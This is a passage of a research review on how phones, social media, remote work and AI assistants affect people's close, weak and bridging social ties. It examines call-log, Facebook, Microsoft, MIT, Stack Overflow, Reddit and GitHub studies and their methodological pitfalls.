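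A randomised trial would cancel out errors that affect both groups equally, such as a question that comes too late in the interview, but not errors that affect one group more than the other. If half the participants receive an assistant and some of them use it to answer the survey, the resulting error would fall mainly on that half, and the analysis would count it as an effect of the assistant. Phoning or visiting a random sample from each group and asking the same questions would show whether the two groups answer the web form differently.

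Question order can also affect the answers. If a questionnaire first asks what people use assistants for, they may take "important matters" to mean emails, code and recipes, and name only the few people with whom they discuss those. Researchers can avoid this by asking about confidants first. They can also ask everyone the same number of follow-up questions, using other topics for people who name few confidants, so that naming fewer people doesn't shorten the survey.

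## 1998 to 2014: mobile phones and the concentration of contact

Phone companies log every call for billing. Researchers who obtained these logs in the 2000s no longer had to rely on people's memories, or on tired respondents to list all their friends. The logs also helped them examine a new worry, raised by several writers on mobile phones, that people would draw closer to a few friends and relatives and neglect everyone else. The 2006 survey, by contrast, had seemed to show Americans losing confidants.

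### The closed circle

The idea developed in Japan, where young people were early users of email on their phones. According to *Japanese Youths Engaging with Mobile ICTs*, from a 2013 conference, Ichiro Nakajima, Keiichi Himeno and Hiroaki Yoshii suggested in 1999 that mobile phones create a "full-time intimate community" of close friends and partners. Joi Ito (2004), describing research by Misa Matsuda, put its size at four or five people. They exchanged messages all day, and the content mattered less than knowing whether the others were awake, on a bus or sad.

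Scott Campbell's *Mobile communication and network privatism* (2015) brought together the later versions of this idea under the name "network privatism". Habuchi argued in 2005 that Japanese teenagers had used pagers to meet strangers, because pager numbers came from a small range and anyone could message one at random. Phone addresses were harder to guess, and teenagers used their phones to stay in constant touch with people they already knew, in what Habuchi called a "telecocoon". Rich Ling wrote in 2008 that small rituals, such as good-night texts and running jokes, might bind a group so tightly that its members neglect their weaker ties. In the same year Kenneth Gergen described "monadic clusters" of like-minded friends who pay little attention to the people physically around them and seldom hear a dissenting opinion.

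Campbell considers it well established that phones strengthen close ties. Few studies had tested whether this weakens other ties. The argument that it does depends on time spent on close ties replacing time spent on others.

Other researchers thought that phones made contact easier across the whole network. Ito and Okabe, in *Mobile Phones, Japanese Youth, and the Re-placement of Social Contact*, interviewed 24 high school and college students and concluded that phones gave teenagers new kinds of social contact. Boase (2009) explained young people's phone email as a way of maintaining large and complex networks. In Boase and Kobayashi's 2005 survey of 501 Tokyo high school students, described by Campbell, 70% disagreed that phone email had reduced the number of friends they were not close to, and 54% said it had helped them make friends outside school. These answers are weak evidence because,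 like those in Pew's survey of internet users, they are people's own judgements of how their social lives had changed.

### What the surveys found

Campbell sorted 19 studies by whether phone use was associated with less contact outside the inner circle, more contact, or no clear difference. Two had some evidence of less contact, eight had some evidence of more, and eleven had results showing no clear difference (two studies are counted twice). Several of the eleven could not have detected a loss, because they measured only the share of calls or texts that went to close or similar people.

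The most consistent evidence for the closed circle came from *Tele-cocooning* (Kobayashi and Boase, 2014), a national survey of Japanese youth. Frequent texters reported more trust in "most people", but they took the phrase to mean friends, family and schoolmates, and the link between texting and trust disappeared once the researchers allowed for this. Frequent texters were also less tolerant of views unlike their own and more cautious about strangers. The researchers measured attitudes and did not count acquaintances, and teenagers who were already wary of strangers may simply have texted their friends more. A similar misunderstanding could affect research on assistants if heavy users count the assistant when asked whether they have "someone" to ask for advice.

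The other evidence of less contact came from Campbell and Kwak's two-wave survey of American adults in 2008. People who used their phones more to keep up relationships talked to fewer strangers in public, but people who used them more to coordinate plans or follow the news talked to more. A study that recorded only total phone use could have missed both effects, and a study that records only hours spent with an assistant could miss similar ones.

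A 2002 Japanese survey measured weak ties by the number of New Year's greeting cards people sent, a clever choice because the custom reaches people the sender may contact only once a year. People who sent more email from computers also sent more cards, while email sent from phones was unrelated to the number of cards.

Phones can also prompt people to contact acquaintances. *Emerging from the cocoon* (Kobayashi, Boase and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment with 193 Japanese participants, using an app that logged communication and reminded some participants to get in touch with people they rarely contacted. Those who got reminders had more contact with weak ties and got more information from them. The experiment provides no evidence about what phones do without such reminders.

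### Why concentration can rise without any loss

Call and text logs show that most of people's contact is with very few others. Campbell cites Norwegian data from 2007 in which people sent, on average, half of their texts to five people. In a 2014 study of three months of Norwegian phone traffic, Ling, Campbell and colleagues found that most calls and texts went to people living nearby.

Whether heavier phone use makes this concentration stronger is a separate question. Miritello, Moro and colleagues (2013), in *Time as a limited resource*, examined 9 billion calls among 20 million customers of a European operator over 11 months. They reasoned that heavy callers would spread their time more evenly than light callers if phones helped people build up weak ties, and less evenly if phones mainly deepened close ones. To measure this they used disparity. If *w* is the time a person spends talking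 to one contact and *s* is the person's total talking time, then

disparity = the sum, over all contacts, of (*w*/*s*)²

Disparity is 1 if all of a caller's time goes to one contact, and 1/*k* if it is divided equally among *k* contacts. Heavy and light callers had about the same disparity, which the researchers took as support for a "no change" model. However, they compared different people during the same period, so this finding does not establish whether people's contact became more concentrated when mobile phones arrived.

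Concentration is a poor measure of loss. Suppose someone makes 100 calls a month, with 40 to a partner, 20 to a sister and 5 to each of eight acquaintances. The table shows three ways this pattern could change.

| | Calls to partner | Calls to sister | Acquaintances called (5 calls each) | Share to partner and sister | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 20 | 8 | 60% | 0.22 |
| Calls partner and sister much more | 100 | 60 | 8 | 80% | 0.35 |
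| Loses touch with four acquaintances | 40 | 20 | 4 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Calls partner and sister half as often | 20 | 10 | 8 | 43% | 0.14 |

Concentration rises most when the person has lost nobody and talks to each acquaintance as often as before. It falls when contact with the two closest people halves, which a researcher could mistake for a broader social life. If people started taking their worries to an assistant instead of a partner, the share of calls going to acquaintances would rise even if they called acquaintances no more often. Researchers can avoid misreading these changes by reporting the number of people contacted and the number of calls to each group, alongside any shares.

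### Granovetter's theory on a national phone network

Researchers also used call records to test Granovetter's argument that close friends share more of their friends than acquaintances do. *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks* (Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues, 2007) used 18 weeks of calls among about a fifth of one country's population. It counted two people as tied if each had called the other, and measured the strength of the tie by their total talking time. For about 95% of ties, the stronger the tie, the more the two people's contacts overlapped. The LinkedIn researchers later used the same measure of overlap. *The Social Bow Tie* (2017) found the same relationship in a European call network and among Indian villagers.

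Onnela and colleagues then deleted ties from a computer model of the network. The network shrank gradually without breaking up when they removed the strongest ties first, but fell apart after losing about 80% of its ties when they removed the weakest first. It broke up sooner, at about 60%, when they started with ties between people who had the smallest share of contacts in common. Shared contacts were therefore a better guide than talking time to which ties held the network together, which is a reason to measure bridging ties directly instead of assuming that they are the weak ones.

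In a simulation of how news spreads, most people first heard it through ties of intermediate strength. Weak ties carried too little conversation, and strong ties mostly connected people who already shared a circle. The researchers assumed that the chance of passing on news grows with talking time. That is reasonable for gossip but less so for a job vacancy, which an acquaintance can mention in a minute.

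### The same number of ties, but different people

Call logs do not show when a relationship ends, because a silence may mean that two people have lost touch or only that they have not yet made their next call. *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction* (Miritello, Lara and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem using 19 months of calls among about 20 million people. Calls on a typical tie were 14 days apart, but the gaps varied widely, so comparing one month with the next makes many continuing relationships appear to have ended. The researchers suspect that this explains earlier reports of 30% to 40% of ties disappearing. They instead studied the middle seven months and used the six months before and after to identify which ties already existed and which survived.

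| When the two people called each other | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Before, during and after the seven months | 47.3% |
| Before and during, but not after | 12.5% |
| During and after, but not before | 14.5% |
| Only during the seven months | 22.2% |
| Before and after, but not during | 3.5% |

On average, people gained about eight ties and lost about eight over seven months, so the number of active ties stayed nearly constant. About 75% of the ties active at the start lasted to the end. By the table's figures, almost two-thirds of the ties that ended had also begun within those seven months. Weak ties were especially short-lived. Of the half of all ties that had fewer than ten calls, only about 20% stayed active throughout.

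An assistant that ended one tie per user over seven months would add one loss to about eight that happen anyway. If people tend to replace the ties they lose, the total might not fall, even if the lost tie was a bridge and the new one was not. A researcher would have to record who left, who arrived, and whether the newcomers knew the rest of the network. But totals are normally steady, so if the average total fell among people given an assistant and not in a comparison group, the fall would be hard to attribute to ordinary turnover.

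People also differ greatly in how quickly they replace their contacts. People the researchers call "social keepers" kept about 90% of their initial ties over the seven months, while "social explorers" kept 52%. If explorers take up assistants sooner than keepers, a comparison of users with non-users would show users losing ties faster even if assistants had no effect. Comparing each person's turnover with their own earlier turnover would remove this bias.

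### Each person's way of dividing calls

Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues, in *Persistence of social signatures in human communication* (2014), followed 24 British students for 18 months as they left school for university or work. They gave each student a phone contract and collected the itemised bills. At the start, middle and end of the study, they asked the students to list their relatives, friends and acquaintances and rate how close they felt to each.

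The researchers ranked each student's contacts by number of calls in every six-month period and calculated the share of calls that went to each rank. They called this set of shares a social signature. The most-called person received 25% of women's calls and 20% of men's, and the top three received 48% and 40%. These shares stayed much the same while the people in the ranks changed. On average, 22% of the people a student called in either of the first two periods were called in both, and even among the five most-called contacts the figure was 39%.

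Individuals also had recognisably different signatures. On a scale where 0 means identical, a student's signatures in consecutive periods were 0.036 apart on average, compared with 0.086 between two different students. The sample was small, but *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks* (2018) later found similar stability in texts as well as calls, and *Communication Now and Then* (2021) found it in historical letters. *Long-term evolution of email networks* (2015) reported that most people's email patterns were stable over three years, though they divided their email fairly evenly among their contacts.

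A stable signature is therefore no evidence that someone has kept their friends. A researcher who compared only people's signatures before and after they began using assistants could miss a large change in whom they talked to.

### What call records catch and what they lose

Surveys and diaries have trouble capturing rare contacts, such as a former colleague whom someone calls once a year. A full year of the caller's phone bills would include that call, with its date and duration. Bills also include people whom respondents forget. Saramäki and colleagues found numbers on students' bills that the students had not listed.

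However, researchers usually remove these contacts when they clean the data. To exclude wrong numbers, businesses and telemarketers, both Onnela and colleagues and Miritello and colleagues kept only ties in which each person had called the other, which removed about half the ties in the 19-month data. Owen's colleague never calls him, so this filter would remove their tie. A study of acquaintances would need a different filter, such as excluding known business numbers.

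Records from a single operator also leave out most of a customer's contacts. Onnela and colleagues' data covered 4.6 million people and 7.0 million ties, about three ties per person. A customer who changes operator can appear to lose every friend at once. Miritello and colleagues removed about 17% of people from their data, largely to avoid this error. The students' itemised bills covered calls to every network, but not the calls they received.

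Contact that moves to another channel can look like contact gained or lost. *Time as a limited resource*, by Miritello and colleagues, cites British figures in which mobile call minutes rose 84%, from 64 billion in 2004 to 118 billion in 2009. Over the same years landline minutes fell from 163 billion to 113 billion, so total calling rose by only about 2%. Texts nearly quadrupled, from 26.9 billion to 103.9 billion. None of these figures include time people spent together in person. Someone who stops calling a friend may now be using a messaging app to talk to them, or living with them.

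Call logs also don't record how people feel. In the students' data, the number of calls accounted for 27% to 39% of the variation in closeness ratings, depending on the survey, which is too little to classify any one tie reliably. Saramäki and colleagues could check this only because they had asked the students to rate their closeness to each person as well as collecting the phone bills.

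## 2010 to 2022: social media and remote work, measured by type of tie

In the 2010s, researchers matched closeness ratings to Facebook's activity logs for thousands of people, whereas Saramäki and colleagues had used the phone bills of 24 students. In 2020, the pandemic changed within a few days how whole workplaces kept in touch. The social media studies could either sort ties by type or establish cause and effect, while the remote work studies came closer to doing both.

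### Closeness ratings joined to Facebook logs

Moira Burke of Facebook and Robert Kraut, who had led the HomeNet trial, studied whether people grow closer to the friends they contact on Facebook. For *Growing Closer on Facebook* (2014), they surveyed users in June, July and August 2011 and matched the answers to Facebook's records of what those users had done on the site. The analysis covers 3,649 people who answered at least two consecutive surveys, and 26,134 of their Facebook friends.

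Each respondent chose up to six people they felt closest to, and the survey software added randomly selected Facebook friends to bring the total to eight. Respondents rated how close they felt to each person on a seven-point scale and said how often the two had talked in person, by phone and online outside Facebook. The friends they chose averaged 6.0 for closeness and the random ones 2.9. The random draw brought in acquaintances that a name generator would have missed.

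The researchers predicted each month's closeness from the previous month's rating and the communication in between. People came to feel closer to friends who sent them messages, comments or wall posts, and to friends whose news they read. "Likes" made no difference. The gains were tiny, and receiving one standard deviation more written communication from a friend in a month went with a rise of 0.02 points. About three-quarters of any gain carried over to the next month, so the model implies a total rise of only about 0.08 points even if the friend kept writing that much indefinitely.

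The gains from direct communication also depended on the type of tie, appearing among people who were not relatives and among people who seldom talked in other ways. Closeness to relatives, partners, housemates and anyone the respondent talked to several times a week stayed the same however much they wrote to each other on the site. If small exchanges matter most where people have little other contact, losing them should also matter most there, although the study did not test this.

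Burke and Kraut acknowledge that their method cannot establish cause. Two friends planning a holiday would probably write to each other more and feel closer even if the writing had no effect. Their respondents were 13.5 years older than a random sample of Facebook users. Respondents rated only Facebook friends, so the study could not detect whether they had stopped seeing acquaintances who were not on the site.

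People can also grow closer without becoming happier. Burke and Kraut (2016) report in *Online or offline* that talking online with friends was associated with better well-being, but just reading about other people was not.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Earlier studies lacked random assignment, and Burke and Kraut had suggested preventing some friends from communicating for a month. In 2018, economists ran a similar test called a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users stop using a technology for a set period. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow described it in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020).

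Researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the midterm elections and asked each for the lowest payment they would accept to give up the site for four weeks. A computer set the offers, so nobody could get more by exaggerating. About 61% named a price below $102. The researchers offered $102 to a randomly chosen part of this group and nothing to the rest, who became the comparison group.

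Everyone in the comparison group had also been willing to quit Facebook for about $100. Otherwise, the researchers would have compared people willing to leave with a mixture that included people who were not, and these two kinds of people probably differ in how much they rely on the site to see their friends. The drawback is that the results apply only to people who would leave for about that amount.

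More than 90% of the people paid to leave Facebook did so, which the researchers checked by looking at their profile pages. Quitting freed about an hour a day. People did not spend that time on other websites, and they used other social media less too. They spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They reported slightly better well-being, knew less about the news, and kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended.

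This is good evidence of displacement by time, because people who stopped using Facebook spent some of the freed hours with others. It is weaker evidence about which relationships gained time, since "family and friends" groups a husband with an old schoolfriend and omits neighbours. The experiment also measured the effect of removing Facebook, which may not be the reverse of the effect of adopting it. If someone had let an acquaintance lapse over years of using the site, a month away would probably not revive the tie. Recent trials that added or removed AI have the same limitation.

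A larger study before the 2020 presidential election had more than 35,000 participants, according to Northeastern Global News' *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) found in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week.

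### Separating remote work from the pandemic

In March 2020 Microsoft told almost all its American employees to work from home. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues) used the change to study how remote work affects ties between coworkers. The data cover the emails, calendars, instant messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 employees from December 2019 to June 2020 (Holtz, 2021). They show who was in touch with whom, but not what was said.

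The pandemic also closed schools and frightened people, so remote work may not have caused every change in employees' ties. To separate the two effects, the researchers used the 18% of employees who had already worked from home before the pandemic. They assumed that any change in this group came from the pandemic alone, and that any change among people newly sent home came from both the pandemic and remote work. For example, if people newly sent home went from 15 bridging ties to 12, while people already at home went from 12 to 11, the pandemic would account for the loss of one tie and remote work for the other two.

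The calculation works only if the pandemic affected both groups equally. Nobody can check that directly, but the number of bridging ties in the two groups moved in parallel before March 2020 and again after the initial change.

People already working from home were also affected when their colleagues left the office. The researchers therefore also compared employees whose colleagues had mostly been remote before the pandemic with employees whose colleagues had mostly been in the office. They found that many of the effects came as much from colleagues' remote work as from an employee's own. The same could happen with assistants. If nine people in an office of ten start asking an assistant for help, the tenth gets fewer questions from colleagues even without using one, so comparing users with non-users in that office would underestimate the effect.

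Yang and colleagues classified ties in three ways. They separated strong ties from weak ones by how much two people interacted. They used the pattern of communication to identify bridging ties, which connected parts of the company that had little other contact, as in Burt's structural holes. The third classification used the company's formal business groups, which did not depend on who talked to whom.

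*The Future of Information Work*, a later article by the research team, reports that remote work reduced the number of bridging ties by 9% and the share of collaboration time that people spent with them by 41%. The share of time spent with weak ties fell by 32%. People were in touch with 7% fewer business groups and spent a 26% smaller share of their time with other groups. Contact within groups increased. According to *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021), people communicated more often with their inner network and built more connections inside it.

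As with phone calls, a falling share can simply mean that contact with other people grew. For time with weak ties to hold steady while its share fell by 32%, total collaboration time would have had to rise by 47%. People sent more emails and messages, but hours in meetings and calls fell by 5%, so an increase that large is unlikely. People probably spent less time with their weak ties. The number of bridging ties fell much less than the time spent on them, so most of the change came from people spending less time on ties they kept, rather than from ties ending.

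Remote work also slowed turnover in employees' networks, as they added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Researchers who counted only lost colleagues might have concluded that remote work made networks more secure.

Technology can also widen contact inside a company. *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (2025) found that workplace social media led employees to pay more attention to events outside their immediate working group, and suggested that it might offset some of the losses from remote work.

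### Email at MIT

Microsoft's employees worked at several sites, so the study could not show whether physical distance was the cause. In *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) examined 18 months of email among 2,834 researchers whose office locations they knew. The researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which halted in-person research on 23 March 2020.

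The researchers counted two people as tied on a given day if each had emailed the other that day. They called a tie weak if the two people had no mutual contact in the email network, following Granovetter's idea of a local bridge. Two old friends in different departments could have a weak tie by this definition. The researchers got very similar results when they defined weak ties by infrequent contact.

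Remote work had no significant effect on the number of ties within or between research units, or on the size of the largest connected group. But when the campus closed, the number of weak ties on a typical weekday fell by 56, or 6.2%, and weak ties that had never appeared before fell by 38.7%. MIT News' *Analysis of email traffic suggests remote work may stifle innovation* quotes one of the researchers as saying that weak ties fell by 38%, but that figure applies only to new ones.

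To estimate the longer effect, the researchers used email sent on weekends, when few people had been in the office anyway, to predict weekday email without the closure. They put the cumulative loss by July 2021 at about 5,100 weak ties, or 1.8 per person. This total seems to add up each week's shortfall rather than count relationships that ended, because 5,100 spread over the 72 weeks of the analysis is about 71 a week, close to the daily drop of 56 at the start. If so, a pair who stayed silent for ten weeks could count ten times.

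The strongest part of the study is the comparison by office distance. The pandemic disrupted everyone's lives, but there is little reason to think the disruption depended on how far apart two people's offices were.

| Where the two people's offices were | Estimated change in new weak ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | +1,765 | +1,682 to +1,843 |
| Different laboratories, up to 150 metres apart | −588 | −738 to −440 |
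| Different laboratories, 150 to 650 metres apart | −2,073 | −7,564 to +3,099 |
| Different laboratories, over 650 metres apart | −138 | −956 to +740 |

New weak ties clearly fell between people in neighbouring laboratories, who would be the most likely to meet by chance in a corridor or café. Carmody and colleagues expected no such fall between people further apart and found no significant one, but the interval for the 150 to 650 metre group is wide enough to include a much larger loss than the one among neighbours. The results are consistent with chance encounters creating weak ties, but they don't rule out other explanations.

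New weak ties within laboratories rose, probably because people began to email small questions that they used to ask across the room. As in the phone records, contact that changed channel looked like new contact. A general move to email should also have raised the number of new weak ties between neighbouring laboratories, so the fall there is more convincing. People with an assistant might not ask a colleague some of those small questions at all.

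MIT reopened its campus in September 2021, with many laboratories in person for at most three days a week. The number of weak ties then rose more sharply than it had at the start of the previous autumn term, but the number of new weak ties was no higher than the researchers' prediction. Their model predicts a full recovery if everyone returns, but this is an assumption about how ties form that the partial return did not test. Carmody and Mazzarello acknowledge that they had only three months of email from before the closure, which limits how well weekend email can predict what would have happened without the closure.

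### Phone locations after a wildfire

The Marshall Fire in Colorado, which began on 30 December 2021, displaced many people. Raipat, Aldrich and Yabe (2026), in *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties*, used phone locations to study who still crossed paths afterwards. They counted an encounter when two people spent more than five minutes within 30 metres of each other at a place such as a café, park or library, in the evening or at a weekend. Average encounters per person fell by 48% between autumn 2021 and the first two months of 2022.

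The researchers then classified a tie as "bonding" if the two people were likely to be similar in race and income, judging by the neighbourhoods they lived in. They classified any other tie as "bridging" if it linked parts of the network with few other connections between them and both people had at least three contacts. Bonding ties are not necessarily close, since two neighbours who have never spoken could have one if they use the same gym.

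The raw falls were similar, about 46% for bonding ties and 50% for bridging ties. The difference appeared when the researchers compared the network with a model, which they built by taking the network from before the fire and removing as many people from each neighbourhood as the fire had displaced, choosing those most likely to have left. The model shows what would have remained if the fire had removed people and everyone else had carried on as before, rather than what would have happened without a fire.

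| Average encounters per person | Before the fire | After the fire, in the model | After the fire, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonding ties | 13.9 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Bridging ties | 18.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |

After the fire, people had about a quarter more encounters through bonding ties than the model predicted, and about a third fewer through bridging ties. Raipat and colleagues conclude that bridging ties are more fragile. The drop in bridging encounters did not appear when they counted only people who had been closer together, though this left them with little data. The months after the fire coincided with midwinter and the height of the Omicron wave of Covid. Both would have kept people out of cafés, and the model's estimate of the fire's effect would include that.

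### Labelling ties before the change

At Microsoft and MIT, ties that depended on chance meetings or small exchanges weakened soon after people left the office, while contact within teams and laboratories held steady or grew. The researchers found this only because they sorted ties by type, as the overall counts at MIT showed no significant change.

Sorting ties by type can also mislead if the change being studied moves a tie from one type to another. MIT's researchers recalculated each day which ties were weak. During the first months of remote work, many ties dropped out of the weak count because the two people had gained a mutual contact, even though they still wrote to each other. The ties themselves lapsed only later.

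The problem is worst when a tie's label depends on how much the two people talk, as with Ruth's phone calls to her friend. Suppose an employee talks to four colleagues for ten hours a month each and to six others for one hour a month each. A researcher calls a tie close if it takes up at least two hours a month, and weak otherwise. The employee then starts using an assistant, talks to two of the four close colleagues for only one hour a month each, and stops talking to three of the other six.

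| | Before | After, keeping the old labels | After, labelling again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ties still in contact | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak ties still in contact | 6 | 3 | 5 |

If the researcher relabels the ties, the assistant seems to have halved the employee's close ties and barely affected the weak ones. With the old labels, the employee is still in touch with all four close colleagues, though much less with two of them, and has lost half of the weak ties.

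The most reliable labels for ties in these studies were ones that communication could not change. Two people's business groups do not change because they email each other less, and the MIT researchers used the pre-closure distance between offices. At Microsoft, the fixed label and the changeable one gave similar results, with 7% fewer business groups and 9% fewer bridging ties, so relabelling probably did not produce the main result. In a survey, closeness ratings and questions about mutual contacts can also serve as fixed labels if they are collected before people start using the assistant.

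Labels assigned before a study begins have drawbacks too. People whom someone meets later have no label, so researchers have to count them separately. A label based on a single month can also reflect a temporary burst of contact. Two colleagues who finished a project in February would seem to be drifting apart by April with or without an assistant, so researchers would still need a comparison group.

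## 2022 to 2026: questions that moved from people to assistants

When Microsoft and MIT sent people home in 2020, those people lost chances to ask colleagues small questions. Since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, people have often had less reason to ask a colleague, even when they could. Researchers have looked for this effect on question sites, in universities and inside companies, and their results conflict.

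### The case for loss at the edge

Julia Freeland Fisher's *The Paradox of Help in the AI Age* (2025) makes the strongest case that people will lose acquaintances because of assistants. Freeland Fisher, who directs education research at the Clayton Christensen Institute, accepts that companion chatbots may compete with close relationships, but argues that tools such as ChatGPT compete best with weak ties. A distant contact may be slow to reply and has little stake in the person asking, while an assistant answers at once. She therefore expects people to turn to acquaintances less and their networks to shrink "from the outside in". She adds that young people who start their careers with an assistant may never build those outer ties.

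The essay *AI's opportunity paradox* explains that people would let their weak ties lapse because they do not need them from day to day and notice the loss only when they look for a job.

The best-supported claim is that acquaintances help people find jobs, and the evidence comes from the LinkedIn experiments. In those experiments, a contact with about ten mutual connections helped more than a contact with none, so Freeland Fisher goes too far when she says that the further people network from their friends, the closer they get to a job.

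She cites surveys of workers to support the claim that assistants outcompete acquaintances. In one by Microsoft, 42% gave AI's constant availability as a reason for using it instead of asking a colleague. In another, about half of Gen Z users preferred ChatGPT to their managers for career advice. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, reported that 64% of respondents had a better relationship with AI than with their colleagues, but Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* notes that this figure covers only workers who said AI made them more productive. Most people deal with their managers and colleagues every week, so these answers do not show that acquaintances lose more to assistants than close friends do.

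There is firmer evidence that AI can do a colleague's share of a task. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on product ideas alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

The claim that people will not notice the loss is plausible but hard to test, because people's own reports of changes in their networks cannot confirm or refute it.

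If assistants have shrunk people's social networks, people must have started asking assistants questions they used to ask other people, and those relationships must then have faded. Most of the evidence since 2022 is about the first claim.

### What happened on question sites

The first sign that questions were moving to assistants came from Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions for strangers to answer. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) uses traffic to other popular websites to estimate how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. By early 2023, it had about a million fewer visitors a day than predicted, a shortfall equal to 12% of its earlier traffic. The number of questions also fell, especially on popular programming languages, for which ChatGPT had plenty of public code to learn from. The users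 who stopped posting tended to be newer ones. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports a drop in posting of about 25% relative to similar sites.

Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit communities on the same programming topics. They suggested that Reddit's "social fabric" protected it, because people go there for company as well as answers. If that is right, assistants mainly replace exchanges in which the other person hardly matters. But the researchers did not measure how attached users were to one another.

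Later work on Reddit explains why estimates disagree. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting, where an assistant is a poor substitute. Relative to the hobby communities, posts asking for advice rose 5.1% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

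They then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. The method still produced "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community had been growing and shrinking at different rates for years. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one that explains things in simple terms, fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year. An earlier study had reported an 8.3% decline across 17 Reddit advice communities, but it compared them only with themselves a year before, so it would not have separated ChatGPT's effect from an existing trend.

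Steady totals could hide a fall in human questions if AI wrote some of the new posts. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through a detector and estimated that the share written by AI had risen two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have to be about 5.1 points to hide an 8.3% decline. The estimate depends on which AI model they used to calibrate the detector, and with three of the four models the margin of error extends past 5.1 points. A hidden decline of that size is therefore unlikely but possible.

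These results are consistent with the fall in posts at Stack Overflow. Programmers may have taken routine coding questions to ChatGPT while people with legal or medical worries kept asking other people. But post counts cannot show whether one person stopped asking and another started. Most people who answer are also strangers to the asker, so even a large fall would be weak evidence of a change in anyone's acquaintances.

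### Fewer partners on GitHub

GitHub, where programmers store code and comment on each other's projects, provides something closer to a count of ties. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025. On average, a developer interacted publicly with 7.4 people a quarter in the year or so before mid-2022 and 5.6 afterwards. Over the same period, saved changes to code rose from 89 to 119 a quarter, while developers reviewed less of other people's code and commented less on their projects.

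Jiang's main result is that developers interacted with more people in their more productive quarters before mid-2022, but this link weakened by about 44% afterwards. It weakened more for asking questions and solving faults than for contacting someone new, which is slight evidence against the idea that assistants mainly stop new ties from forming.

The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. The baseline began in early 2021, when the pandemic had moved more of working life online than usual, and developers may since have moved conversations to private channels such as Slack. Jiang also surveyed developers about when they started using AI, and the link weakened after each person's starting date rather than at the same time for everyone. However, only 237 of the 2,743 people invited gave usable answers, and they had chosen when to start using AI.

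### Students, engineers and new employees

For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said that help from other students now often involved AI. Some students who asked for help were told to ask ChatGPT. Others asked a friend, who put the question to ChatGPT and passed on the answer. One woman whose friends thanked her for such an answer told the interviewer, "I did nothing." Another, who never used AI herself, said she still received its answers through friends.

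A survey of who helps whom would miss this change, because the two friends are still in touch and one still names the other as a source of help. It would more easily detect the other changes that students described. Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their community, including isolation. One said that the group chats for her classes, once full of homework questions, had gone quiet. Another had stopped browsing such forums to see what other people were asking. A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society said that beginners had much less contact with experienced students. Freeland Fisher expects ties like these never to form.

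Hou and colleagues describe the changes as anecdotal. Their interviewers asked directly whether AI had affected students' relationships, which may have led students to blame AI for changes with other causes. Most fourth-year students in 2024 had also started university during the pandemic, when group chats replaced conversations after class. Those chats would probably have become quieter even without AI.

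Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported a similar shift among its own staff in 2025. According to Axios, some engineers took questions to Claude that they used to ask colleagues, and some had fewer opportunities for mentoring and collaboration. One employee said it was "sad" to need other people less. The company's engineers use AI far more than most workers do, so their experience may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere, or it may be a special case. Edwige Sacco, head of workforce innovation at the consulting firm KPMG, told Axios that people use AI to rehearse conversations before having them with a person. She had seen no data showing that people interacted less about things that matter.

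If Sacco is right, an assistant might sometimes lead to a conversation that would not otherwise have happened. A Dutch study helps identify who might benefit. Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* followed more than 400 people who had been in their jobs for less than six months through several waves of surveys. Newcomers who wanted to stand out as competent tended to ask colleagues for help, while those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent tended to ask AI. Help from AI was associated with getting work done faster, and help from colleagues with stronger social bonds and a sense of belonging.

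This is another reason to distrust a simple comparison of heavy and light users, since people who fear looking foolish might have asked colleagues few questions even without AI. Zhao does not report that newcomers who asked AI more asked colleagues less. The survey still gives reason to worry about fearful newcomers, because an assistant lets them avoid conversations that might have made them less afraid.

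### What office workers say they would do

In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with written scenarios to separate the effect of AI from differences between people. The 248 participants, American office workers who used AI at work at least a few times a week, each read about ten situations in which they had a task due that day and had done it with AI or without. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback. The researchers analysed 2,444 ratings.

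On average, intentions to seek help were 0.24 points lower when the task involved AI. Willingness to involve the colleague, scored separately, fell by a similar amount. The effect on seeking help depended on the task.

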